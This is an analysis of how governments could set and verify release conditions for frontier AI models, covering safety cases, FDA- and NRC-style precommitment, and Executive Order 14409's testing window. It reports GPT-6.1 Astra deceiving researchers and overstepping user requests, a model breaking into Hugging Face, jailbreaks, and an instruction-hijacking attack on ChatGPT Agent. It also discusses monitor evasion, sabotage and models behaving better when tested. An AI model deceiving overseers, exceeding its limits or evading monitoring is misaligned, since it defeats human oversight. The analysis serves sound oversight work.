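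An inspector who checks a model against a list of required safeguards can confirm that a filter exists without learning how well it works. A filter that stops half of all dangerous requests meets a requirement to have a filter as fully as one that stops nearly all of them. Lists also go out of date, and some items don't suit every model. For example, nobody can monitor the users of an open-weight model. Lists work best for protecting weights, because security engineers already know which practices help. They are least useful against the danger that a model will act against its developer's wishes, because there are few proven safeguards to list. Stelling and colleagues found that companies mostly described open research directions for this danger.

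A government can require that a model's safeguards withstand a deliberate attack. The parties agree what the attackers will try to obtain, how much they know about the defences and how long they have. The attackers have to test the version that the developer will release, with the same filters and monitoring.

Astra's 91.5% refusal rate for hacking requests shows why these details matter. If every attempt were independent, an attacker who tried n times would succeed at least once with a probability of

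1 − 0.915ⁿ,

which is about 59% for ten attempts and 90% for twenty-six. Real attempts aren't independent. A request that fails once will probably fail again in similar words, and OpenAI might close the account long before the twenty-sixth try. But a minimum refusal rate per request would take no account of either retries or account closures. Testers would do better to measure whether an attacker succeeds over a whole campaign with monitoring switched on.

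A test in which every attack fails can also be weaker evidence than it looks. If n independent attempts all fail, testers can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below roughly 3/n. Supporting a limit of 1% therefore takes about 300 failed attempts, and supporting a limit of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. The calculation covers only the methods the testers tried. Someone may find a new way around the safeguards a week after launch, so the condition has to include repeat tests and a deadline for repairs. For misuse by people, this kind of testing is still the best evidence a government can get before release, because its own staff can run the attack.

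### Limits on risk and safety cases

A government could also set a numerical limit on risk and let the developer choose the safeguards. But risk is as hard to estimate here as when setting thresholds, because the developer has to multiply four uncertain numbers: how many groups try to misuse a model each year, how likely each is to get past the safeguards, how likely the model's help is to make the difference, and how likely the attack is then to succeed. Suppose the product is 1 in 10,000, but each number could be wrong by a factor of three. If all four err in the same direction, the true risk could be as low as about 1 in 800,000 or as high as about 1 in 120. An official and a developer could therefore disagree in good faith, on the same evidence, about whether the model met a limit of 1 in 1,000. China's numerical pass marks are easier to apply because they are based on counts of unsafe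 answers, but those counts don't estimate harm.

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. British law has required such cases for offshore oil platforms since the 1990s. The developer starts with the conclusion it wants to establish, breaks it into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each one, so that a reviewer can look for the weakest. Stelling and colleagues note that cases for frontier AI typically rely on arguments about:

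- inability, meaning that the model lacks the skill to cause the harm;
- control, meaning that safeguards would prevent the harm even if the model had the skill;
- alignment, meaning that the model is unlikely to attempt it.

Anthropic has published several documents that come close to a safety case. It wrote an early one, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), in October 2025 as practice for possible obligations under its own policy. The report concluded that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe.

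Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is far more detailed. Its 186 pages cover the company's models as of 15 July, including Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable model that Anthropic used only internally. One section deals with misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic considered eight ways this could lead to disaster, such as a model sabotaging safety research, planting back doors in code or poisoning the training data of later models. It rated the overall risk as low, up from very low in February, though it thought the evidence could still plausibly support the earlier rating.

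The argument has eight numbered claims. Several depend heavily on the first, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which Anthropic defines as the ability to get around the oversight it uses to notice bad behaviour. Anthropic had seen no sign of severe hidden misalignment and concluded that there was probably none, which follows only if the signs would have been visible.

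A short calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose that reviewers begin with a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden tendency. If monitoring would expose such a tendency 90% of the time and nothing turns up, the chance falls to

(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) ≈ 1.1%.

If monitoring would expose a tendency only 30% of the time, a clean record lowers the chance that the model has it to about 7%. The same record can support very different conclusions depending on the detection rate, which nobody can measure directly for tendencies that haven't been observed.

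Safety cases suit frontier AI because the developer can use whatever evidence fits each new model. They also give outsiders a specific argument to criticise. But the developer chooses both the claims and the evidence, and a government needs very capable staff to find any gaps in a 186-page argument. The government also has to decide how convincing the case must be, preferably before reading it.

### How the FDA agrees a drug trial before it starts

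The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has long agreed on tests with drug companies before anyone knows the results. A company that wants to sell a new drug must show that it works, usually through large trials that take years. If the agency decides afterwards that a trial measured the wrong thing, the company has wasted its money and patients have taken risks for little benefit. Since 1997, federal law has therefore let companies seek agreement on a trial's design in advance, through a special protocol assessment.

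The company sends the FDA the full trial plan, ideally at least 90 days before the trial starts, along with specific questions. The plan sets out which patients can enrol, how many the trial needs, what treatment they will get and how statisticians will analyse the results. It also names the primary endpoint, the outcome that decides whether the trial succeeded, such as the number of patients who have a stroke. The FDA aims to reply within 45 days. If it objects, the company can revise and resubmit the plan or ask for a meeting. If it agrees, it confirms this in writing, and its reviewers have to respect the agreement when the results come in.

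The FDA has agreed only that the trial's design and planned analysis are adequate. This doesn't guarantee approval, because the drug may fail the trial, or pass it and turn out to have unacceptable side effects.

After the trial begins, the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act allows changes to the agreement only if the company consents in writing or the director of the FDA division reviewing the drug finds that a "substantial scientific issue" essential to judging its safety or effectiveness has emerged since the trial began. The director must put this decision in writing and offer the company a meeting to document the issue. Under FDA guidance, a company can also lose the protection of the agreement if it departs from the agreed plan or has given the agency false or incomplete information.

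In October 2013, the FDA used its power to withdraw an agreement with the company Amarin. They had agreed that a trial called ANCHOR would test whether the fish-oil drug Vascepa lowered triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood, in patients already taking statins. The drug did lower them. But large trials of other drugs had meanwhile failed to show that lowering triglycerides in such patients prevented heart attacks and strokes, so the FDA decided that lower triglycerides were no longer good evidence of benefit. A later trial counted heart attacks, strokes and deaths directly and found that Vascepa reduced them, which ANCHOR had not shown. The FDA approved that use in 2019.

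### How the NRC fixes acceptance criteria before construction

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission used to license a nuclear plant's construction first and decide only later whether to license its operation. Owners could spend billions before they knew whether they could run the plant. The Shoreham plant on Long Island cost about $6 billion and never operated commercially because of a dispute about evacuation plans.

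In 1989 the NRC introduced a combined licence, and Congress wrote it into the Atomic Energy Act in 1992. The licence covers both construction and operation, but the owner may load fuel only after the plant meets a set of criteria that the licence already contains. The process has five main steps:

1. The company proposes a set of inspections, tests, analyses and acceptance criteria. For pressurised parts, for example, it promises that they will hold at their design pressure, commits to testing them with water, and accepts that it must produce a report concluding that the results meet the engineering code.
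2. The NRC grants the licence only if it finds that these criteria are necessary and sufficient. Meeting them has to give reasonable assurance that the owner has built the plant, and will run it, in line with the licence and the law.
3. During construction, the owner carries out the tests and notifies the NRC as it meets each criterion. NRC inspectors check a sample of the work.
4. At least 180 days before the planned fuel loading, the NRC announces it publicly. Anyone affected has 60 days to request a hearing, but has to show that the plant has missed or will miss a criterion and that this matters for safety.
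5. The commission makes a formal finding that the plant meets every criterion, and the owner can then load fuel.

Vogtle Unit 3 in Georgia was the first reactor to complete this process. The NRC granted its licence in February 2012 and made the final finding in August 2022, when the licence contained 398 criteria. The criteria could change between those dates only through formal procedures, but the NRC could still impose new requirements if it needed them to protect the public.

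A weakness of this system is that the NRC depends partly on the owner's own engineers, since many of the criteria require a report that reaches a particular conclusion. Inspectors can compensate by watching tests and checking samples, because they know what a correctly made pressure vessel looks like.

### What AI regulators can borrow

Governments and AI developers could adopt the order of events from both procedures without much difficulty, by writing down the test, the analysis and the passing result before the developer has a model to test. They could also follow the nuclear rules and limit arguments just before launch by requiring anyone who wants to stop the release at that stage to point to a criterion that the model fails.

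The FDA's rules on reopening an agreement would be just as useful. If someone discovered a new way to defeat safeguards after the parties had signed, a government could treat it as the equivalent of the "substantial scientific issue" the FDA requires, give its reasons in writing and ask for another test. It could not reopen the agreement merely because a new minister preferred stricter terms, and the developer could not lower the passing result because its latest model had missed it.

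AI testers, however, have not settled on what to measure. Once the FDA doubted that triglycerides were a good measure, it could ask for a trial that counted heart attacks. AI testers cannot run the equivalent trial, which would mean giving a model to half the world and counting the additional biological attacks. They will have to rely on refusal rates and simulated break-ins instead, and researchers may discover, as the FDA did with ANCHOR, that a measure that seemed reasonable does not predict the harm. This will probably happen more often with AI than with drugs, so the government will need to reopen agreements more often.

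AI models also change much faster than drugs or reactors. A drug's molecule stays the same after approval, and the NRC can certify a standard reactor design once and let several plants use it. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October. A review as long as the 45 days that the FDA allows itself for a trial plan could have taken up most of the time between the two launches. A developer can also alter a model's behaviour after release by giving it new tools or instructions, without changing its weights. An advance agreement would have to apply one set of tests to a series of models and specify which changes require repeating them.

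Some models can recognise that they are being tested, which drugs and pressure vessels cannot do, and may behave better as a result. An AI regulator therefore has to ask whether the test result would have been the same if the model had believed the situation was real, and nobody yet has a reliable way to tell.

Finally, the FDA and the NRC have the legal power to refuse permission and staff who specialise in the decision. The Federation of American Scientists proposes borrowing some expertise for voluntary American testing. The Defense Department would name federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the standards for the hacking test under Executive Order 14409. Federal agencies would still make the final decisions. These centres already have secure facilities and take no money from the developers. The extra review would take time, but it would give the NSA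 director's decisions an outside check.

### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the press that the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond a user's request without checking first (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

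The *Journal* gave a similar account. According to the summary in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), the model failed to follow instructions in internal tests and tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI had expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at handling tasks without human help. These faults would do the most damage in such tasks, because nobody would be checking each step.

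OpenAI applied its own standard and made the decision itself, which is good evidence that a developer can hold back a valuable product for safety reasons without a government forcing it to. It is much weaker evidence about the standard itself, because OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework set levels for abilities such as hacking but none for how often a model may deceive people. An outsider therefore can't tell how far GPT-6.1 Astra fell short, or whether OpenAI will hold its next model to the same standard.

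The case also shows why release conditions must cover a model's behavior as well as its abilities. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra even though the model had reached the Critical level for hacking, but stopped its successor because of how the successor behaved. A government that tested only for hacking, as Executive Order 14409 provides, could have missed the problem.

To make such a condition checkable, the parties could first agree on what counts as a failure. They might give a model 1,000 long tasks with clear limits on what it may do, then count the tasks in which it oversteps those limits or gives a false account of its work. The government would set the maximum number of failures beforehand and keep the tasks secret. It would also need to replace them regularly, since a developer could otherwise train a model to do well on familiar tasks without making it more honest elsewhere. Cotra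 (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outsiders already struggle to tell whether companies have just trained their models to game the alignment benchmarks.

According to Ray, Jain said that OpenAI wants to develop its models safely whether it releases them or only uses them internally. A condition that applied only to release would have kept GPT-6.1 Astra from customers but still let OpenAI use it on its own code. The government would need to ask what a developer does with a model that fails to meet the condition.

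### METR reviews Anthropic's risk report

On 20 October 2026, three METR researchers published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assesses that section of the company's August report. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers kept their conclusions.

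Their best guess was that, as of July, Anthropic was right to rate the risk as low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. In a safety case, this is called an inability argument. They were much less convinced by the control and alignment arguments, which rely on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

Jurkovic and colleagues nevertheless called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This bears on the claim about covert capabilities, because Anthropic can't infer much from having seen no hidden tendency if its monitoring would probably miss one.

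A reviewer can agree that a model's risk is low and still reject the developer's argument for that conclusion, so a release condition has to specify whether the reviewer must accept the argument too. Anthropic would have passed if it had needed only an outside opinion that the risk was low, but would have failed if it had needed to demonstrate this with adequate evidence. The stricter condition is better for future models, because the argument that a model is unable to cause harm gets weaker as models become more capable.

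Testing whether a model meets release conditions is getting harder. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5 before release using 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had tried could solve, and METR could not establish an upper limit on its abilities. Based partly on additional information from Anthropic, METR still judged that the model likely could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. But it wanted more time, evaluations and information before giving a more confident answer.

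Some evidence about a model's safety is available only after release. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March, it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without major incidents. It also worried that the model's awareness of being evaluated might have made Anthropic's alignment tests less reliable, and noted that the tests had missed some minor misbehaviour. A government deciding before release would not have had the evidence from public use and would have had to rely more on those tests.

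Two further publications in November concerned the danger that AI might speed up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said it was plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic had changed its threshold for automated AI research since its previous risk report. Companies will sometimes have good reasons to do this, but under rules like the FDA's, Anthropic would have needed the regulator's consent.

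METR had much more access this time, but Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and disclose that the redactions affected important evidence. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers had to trust METR's judgement on points where other experts might have disagreed.

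A government could avoid part of this problem by making access to the unredacted evidence a condition of release, with legal penalties for officials who leak it. It could also test the developer's monitoring directly, by planting records of known misbehaviour among a model's ordinary activity and counting how many the monitors catch. If they caught all of 300 planted cases, the government could be fairly confident that they miss fewer than 1% of cases like those. This would give the government its own measurement in place of a general assurance about monitoring, though it would not cover kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had thought to plant.

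Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, thinks it is too early to talk about verifying safety cases. She says companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise for anyone to confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. She wants companies and outside investigators to publish far more of their raw evidence first, so that other developers can copy what works, scientists outside the industry can join the debate, and everyone can judge whether the evaluators are any good. On that view, the most useful condition a government could impose now for misalignment would be to require developers to disclose their test results, monitoring failures and any incidents they had seen before they release a model.

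## Advance notice and government testing before release

A government can check a release condition only if it hears about the model in time and its staff can test it. People who call for "early access" often fail to distinguish three promises. Notice means the developer tells the government a model is coming. Access means government testers can use the model. A hold means the developer doesn't release the model until the testers have a result.

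A developer can warn governments about a model without letting them test it. In August 2026, OpenAI publicly announced that Astra might have reached the company's Critical level for hacking, but the announcement did not entitle any government to test the model. Even when governments do test a model before release, they may have no power to delay it. American and British government testers examined a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its launch in October 2024, but the arrangement was voluntary and Anthropic was free to launch the model whatever they found.

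Developers can delay or limit a release without a law requiring it, either at a government's request or on their own initiative. In June 2026, OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 to the US government and then, at the government's request, limited the launch to about 20 organisations that officials had approved, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. That summer, OpenAI also delayed parts of Astra's development and release because of its own tests.

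If a test shows that a model can break into hospital networks, officials who have early access but no power to delay the release can warn the hospitals and ask the developer to wait. If the developer launches anyway, the hospitals may have only days to fix their systems. Giving notice costs a developer almost nothing, but delaying a release can cost it weeks of sales, so a company that readily agrees to "early access" has probably not agreed to wait.

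### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Section 3 sets up a system that gives the government notice of new models and access to them, but no power to hold back their release. The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, 60 days to design the system. They had to consult the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, but Commerce did not get a leading role.

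Clause (a) calls for a classified benchmark of hacking ability and a threshold above which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The director of the NSA decides whether a model is covered after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and defence officials. A model that excelled at designing biological weapons but was poor at hacking would not be covered.

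Officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company may never learn exactly why its model is over the threshold. The law firm Latham & Watkins advises developers of models with strong hacking skills to expect to ask the government whether they are covered. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), another law firm, points out that classification may also let officials widen or narrow the review without telling the public. One advantage of secrecy is that developers can't tune a model to a test they haven't seen.

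Clause (b) describes a voluntary framework with three parts:

- **Designation.** Developers can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. The order sets no deadline for the question or for the answer.
- **Access.** They can give the government a covered model for up to 30 days, subject to protections for trade secrets and against leaks, hacking and disloyal staff.
- **Partners.** They can work with the government to choose the trusted partners that will receive the model early. The order gives no criteria for choosing them.

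"Up to 30 days" sets a maximum but no minimum, so a developer that handed over its model for two days would still have taken part. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists three possible gaps in the system: reviews that are too short, developers who decline to join, and a narrow definition of covered models. It also warns that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could attract attackers.

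Under clause (c), nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause limits only what officials can do under section 3, and section 5 preserves agencies' powers under other laws, so the order does not guarantee that the government will never block a release. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used one of those powers, export control, against two Anthropic models. Davis Wright Tremaine had raised the possibility that officials might use the timing of early access to extract concessions from developers without issuing a formal demand.

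Under Section 5, the order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court. If officials kept a model for 45 days, the developer could not use the 30-day limit as grounds to sue. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the agencies finalised the detailed framework in August but did not publish it. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether it fills any of these gaps.

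### Thirty days before trusted partners get the model

Many reports of the order misstated the review window. Fortune (2026) wrote that the government would vet models for up to a month before their public release, and the law firm King & Spalding also counted the 30 days back from public release. In the order, the 30 days are counted back from when developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners". The word "other" suggests that the government counts itself as the first trusted partner.

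The difference can delay public release by weeks or months. Suppose a developer gives the government a model on 1 March and uses the full 30 days. Trusted partners would receive it on 31 March. If they spent 60 days using it to find and repair flaws in their own networks, the public would get it on 30 May, 90 days after the government did. The order doesn't limit how long the partners' stage can last, so the total could be longer.

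The misreading also makes the government's position look weaker than it is. If officials keep their access while the partners are using the model, they can keep testing for all 90 days. But they can no longer confine a dangerous ability to the government and the developer, because some partners already have access to it.

### How the window shrank from 90 days to 30

The White House had scheduled the signing of an executive order on AI for 21 May 2026. The draft, which Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reproduces in full, allowed the government up to 90 days with a covered model. Some of the companies involved preferred a shorter period, such as 14 days, according to Gold and Holmes's *White House postpones executive order on AI*.

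The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already flying to Washington. Trump told reporters that the order "could've been a blocker". An official quoted by Lawfare blamed a call to the president from David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI. According to Gizmodo, Sacks had argued that companies were already cooperating, that reviews could slow them down and help China, and that a voluntary system might later become compulsory. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg also reportedly opposed the order, while OpenAI reportedly supported it (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

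When he signed twelve days later, the review window had been cut to 30 days. Section 3 was otherwise almost identical to the draft, and the clause denying any licensing requirement was unchanged. The industry had therefore won a much shorter review, but no new protection against the voluntary system becoming compulsory, as Sacks reportedly feared it would.

The bargaining was over a maximum period, so the compromise matters less than it seems. A company that wanted to give officials only 14 days could have done so under the 90-day draft and still can under the signed order. The maximum matters mostly because companies and officials are likely to treat it as the normal period, and because a company under political pressure can cite it when officials ask for more time.

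### What government testers received and found

The American government first arranged this kind of access in August 2024, when its AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive major new models before and after their public release. It also planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements.

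The two institutes tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet together that autumn. They asked it questions about biology, gave it hacking and programming tasks, and tried to get past its refusals. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reports mostly unremarkable results. The model solved 32.5% of the American institute's 40 public hacking challenges, one challenge fewer than the best older model, which solved 35%. It solved 36% of the British institute's apprentice-level challenges, compared with 29% for the best older model.

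The testers had more success against the model's safeguards. The American institute got past the version it tested in most cases, using publicly available jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model answer requests it is meant to refuse. The British institute found it could routinely get past the safeguards. Both institutes gave Anthropic their findings before the launch, and Anthropic released the model on 22 October. Nobody had agreed beforehand how many successful jailbreaks would be too many, so the results did not trigger any action.

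The institutes published their findings on 19 November, four weeks after the release, but the British institute kept its biology results private. The report did not state how long the testers had access to the model, only that the period was limited and that more time could have changed the conclusions. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* records that the institutes also jointly tested o1 before its release that December.

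By 2025 the testers were getting much more than a finished model. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists what the British institute received for its work on safeguards against biological misuse:

- prototypes of the safeguards;
- versions of the models with some protections removed;
- OpenAI's internal rules on what counts as misuse;
- the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations;
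- the ability to have particular defences switched off, so that testers could study the others separately.

This work began in May 2025 and continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The teams met about once a week. The British testers attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the testers attacked it again. They sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI says that towards the end, a successful attack required sophisticated methods and set off so many warnings that an ordinary user would probably have lost their account.

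CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, but found two important flaws after the release. At first its staff thought that attackers couldn't exploit the flaws. They then combined them with a trick that hijacks the agent's instructions. This attack worked about half the time, and could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

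Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a similar arrangement, in which both governments tested several versions of its filters before and after the release of models such as Claude Opus 4. One attack led the company to redesign the filters' structure instead of just blocking that attack. The companies wrote these accounts themselves and wanted to praise the partnership, but the accounts describe specific faults and repairs, so they are fairly good evidence that the testing improved the products.

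In May 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, extending American testing to three more developers. According to NIST, the agreements also allow testing in classified facilities and participation by experts from other agencies. Later that month, Gold and Holmes noticed that the announcement of the agreements had disappeared from the Commerce Department's website.

### CAISI's limits and a dispute with Britain

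CAISI has a small budget for this work. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put its funding for 2026 at about $15 million and reported that the UK AI Security Institute had almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. The White House removed Collin Burns in April 2026 after four days, and his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months*.

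In June, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the executive order, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let publication resume. In his letter, included in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), he argues that CAISI helps other researchers by publishing its findings and had warned businesses this way about security flaws in Chinese models.

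In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK AI Security Institute until American officials had tested them, according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the British testers. A senior official said the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners.

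The administration dropped the request within weeks, according to a *Telegraph* report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). But the episode exposed a problem for any developer that deals with more than one government. If the United States takes 30 days and Britain then takes another 30, the release is delayed 60 days for tests that could have run at the same time, as they did in 2024. Otherwise, the second government gets only the time left before the launch, which may be none. Two allied governments could avoid both outcomes by agreeing on a shared starting date, even if each kept some of its results secret.

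### Whether a government test has stopped a release

Government testers have changed safeguards many times, but none of these published accounts describes a government stopping or postponing a launch because of its own testers' results. The closest case is the export-control order of June 2026. CAISI appears to have tested one of the affected Anthropic models days before Anthropic took it offline, but Transformer found that CAISI's evaluations seemed to have had little influence on the decision. Transformer attributed the outcome to a struggle between presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

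The tests may have worked even though they blocked no launches. OpenAI's and Anthropic's fixes may have removed problems that would otherwise have justified a delay, and the models of 2024 were too weak at hacking for a delay to make much sense. Some results are also secret. Transformer noted that the safety documents for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several weaknesses that the British institute found and none that CAISI found. The British institute's larger staff may explain the difference, but a developer could not have published anything CAISI found in a classified test.

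Still, governments have so far had most success using their expertise to find faults in models. This works well without the power to delay a release because the developer usually wants to fix the faults. It would work much less well if testers found a danger that the developer couldn't fix by its launch date. Nobody has publicly tested a voluntary agreement in that situation.

### The cost of waiting

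In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, published on 20 November 2026, METR reported that the length of task AI models can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. It measures a task by the time a skilled person would need, and counts the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Since 3.6 months is about 109.5 days, a window of d days lets the best models' task length grow by a factor of

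2^(d/109.5).

The table applies this to the windows under discussion in 2026, on the assumption that the best models can do 20-hour tasks on the day a review begins.

| Window | Where it comes from | Growth during the window | Task length at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | Preferred by some companies in May | 1.09 times | 22 hours |
| 30 days | The signed order | 1.21 times | 24 hours |
| 45 days | A Senate bill | 1.33 times | 27 hours |
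| 90 days | The May draft | 1.77 times | 35 hours |

The model under review doesn't improve during the review. The growth roughly measures how far other models advance in the meantime, including any that rivals release without a review. After 14 days, the model has lost little of its value, but after 90 days it may look like the previous generation. The estimate is uncertain because progress comes in jumps, so a rival might release nothing for a month or something much better the next day. METR's tasks are also mainly about software, and hacking ability could grow faster or slower.

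The same calculation applies to the public's wait. In the earlier example, the government kept the model for 30 days and trusted partners had it for 60 more, so ordinary customers waited 90 days. The relevant growth over that period was 1.77 times, but the order's own 30-day window accounts for only 1.21 times.

Long review periods also overlap. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. GPT-6.1 Astra was planned for release in October, so a 90-day review would have had to start by 2 August, a month before GPT-6 Astra came out. Government testers would have been examining both at once, along with models from other companies.

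Short windows can be enough if the testers are ready. GPT-6 Astra's completed runs on the Zero Energy range took a median of 42.6 hours. Fewer than eight such runs would fit into 14 days if done in sequence, but testers with enough computers can do dozens at once. Building the range took five months, so that work had to start before the model arrived. Repairs are harder to speed up. OpenAI and the British institute needed weeks of attacks and fixes to strengthen the biological safeguards in 2025. A government that wants faults repaired before release should finish most of its testing in the first half of the window, so the developer has time to make changes and the testers can check them.

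Officials also want advance notice so they can repair government networks before attackers get a model that can break into them. Repairs may take longer than finding out what the model can do, so for this purpose, early notice with a short description of the model's abilities could be more useful than an extra week of access.

### Starting and restarting the clock

Executive Order 14409 sets its timing by counting back from the date a developer plans to give the model to other trusted partners. This rule is simple, but the developer chooses the date and can change it. The order's access provision also applies to covered models, and nobody knows whether a model is covered until the NSA director decides. If a company asks for that decision ten days before its planned launch and receives it a week later, three days remain before the launch.

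It would be better to start the waiting period on the day the testers receive everything they need: a nearly final model, a version without safeguards, the tools customers will get, documentation and enough computing power to run the tests. The developer could then shorten its wait by delivering early, and couldn't run down the waiting period by sending a model that didn't work. The government would have to confirm within a day or two that the delivery was complete, or it could delay the start by repeatedly asking for one more document.

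Developers also update models after release. In August 2026 OpenAI released updated versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna under the same names and with the same safeguards, after rating both High for hacking, below Critical, in its own assessment. An agreement that identified models by name would not have distinguished the updated versions from the earlier ones.

The British tests of Claude Mythos show why an update can matter. The newer version scored better on The Last Ones, though that could easily have been chance. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, it also beat Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had beaten, in three of ten attempts. A government that had tested only the older version would have given the operators of power stations and factories too little information.

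Restarting a 30-day clock for every update would be a mistake because it would delay security repairs. OpenAI would have had to leave ChatGPT Agent open to attack for a month instead of a day. The agreement could let developers immediately release repairs that only tighten safeguards, provided they notify the testers. For other updates, the testers could rerun a short set of agreed tests in two or three days, and the 30-day clock would restart only if the new version outscored the old one by more than a margin set in advance. Small updates could still add up to a large change, so the testers should compare each version with the last one that had a full review.

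### Models used inside the company before any notice

A testing window that ends with release can miss months in which a company's own staff already use the model. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, calls this the undisclosed-models loophole. Its *Under the Radar* estimates that in early 2026 the best models inside the leading companies were about two months ahead of the best public ones. At the rate METR has measured, models two months ahead can complete tasks nearly 1.5 times as long. The gap can be wider for a single model. For example, OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it four months later.

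Executive Order 14409 offers access only to models that a developer plans to release. Developers can ask about a model under development, but it is unclear whether the government could test it at that stage. A company that never releases anything could stay outside the system entirely. Safe Superintelligence, for example, had not released anything.

An AI model can cause harm before its release. Thieves can steal it, employees can misuse it, and it can do harm by itself. For example, agents running on an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems during a hacking test. A review timed to end just before release could have started after the break-in.

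The institute proposes three possible remedies:

1. Officials could interpret the existing voluntary framework as covering undisclosed models.
2. The president could require leading companies to hand such models over for testing.
3. Companies could report regularly, perhaps monthly, on their best internal models' test scores, on how much computing power those models use and on any security weaknesses.

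For the first two, the institute wants access to begin as soon as a model equals or beats the company's previous best on the classified benchmark. This would be difficult to run because a model improves continuously during training, so a company might set several new records in a week. Each handover would also increase the risk of theft by creating another copy of the model, or at least another way to access it. A trigger that required a substantial improvement over the last model tested would be more manageable.

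Regular reporting is the easiest first step, because it gives the government notice without requiring it to test everything. Officials could then ask for access when a report showed a large jump in test scores. But they would be relying on the developer's own scores, and a company that wanted to avoid attention could test its internal models less thoroughly. The rules on how thoroughly developers must test before a release would therefore need to cover these reports too.

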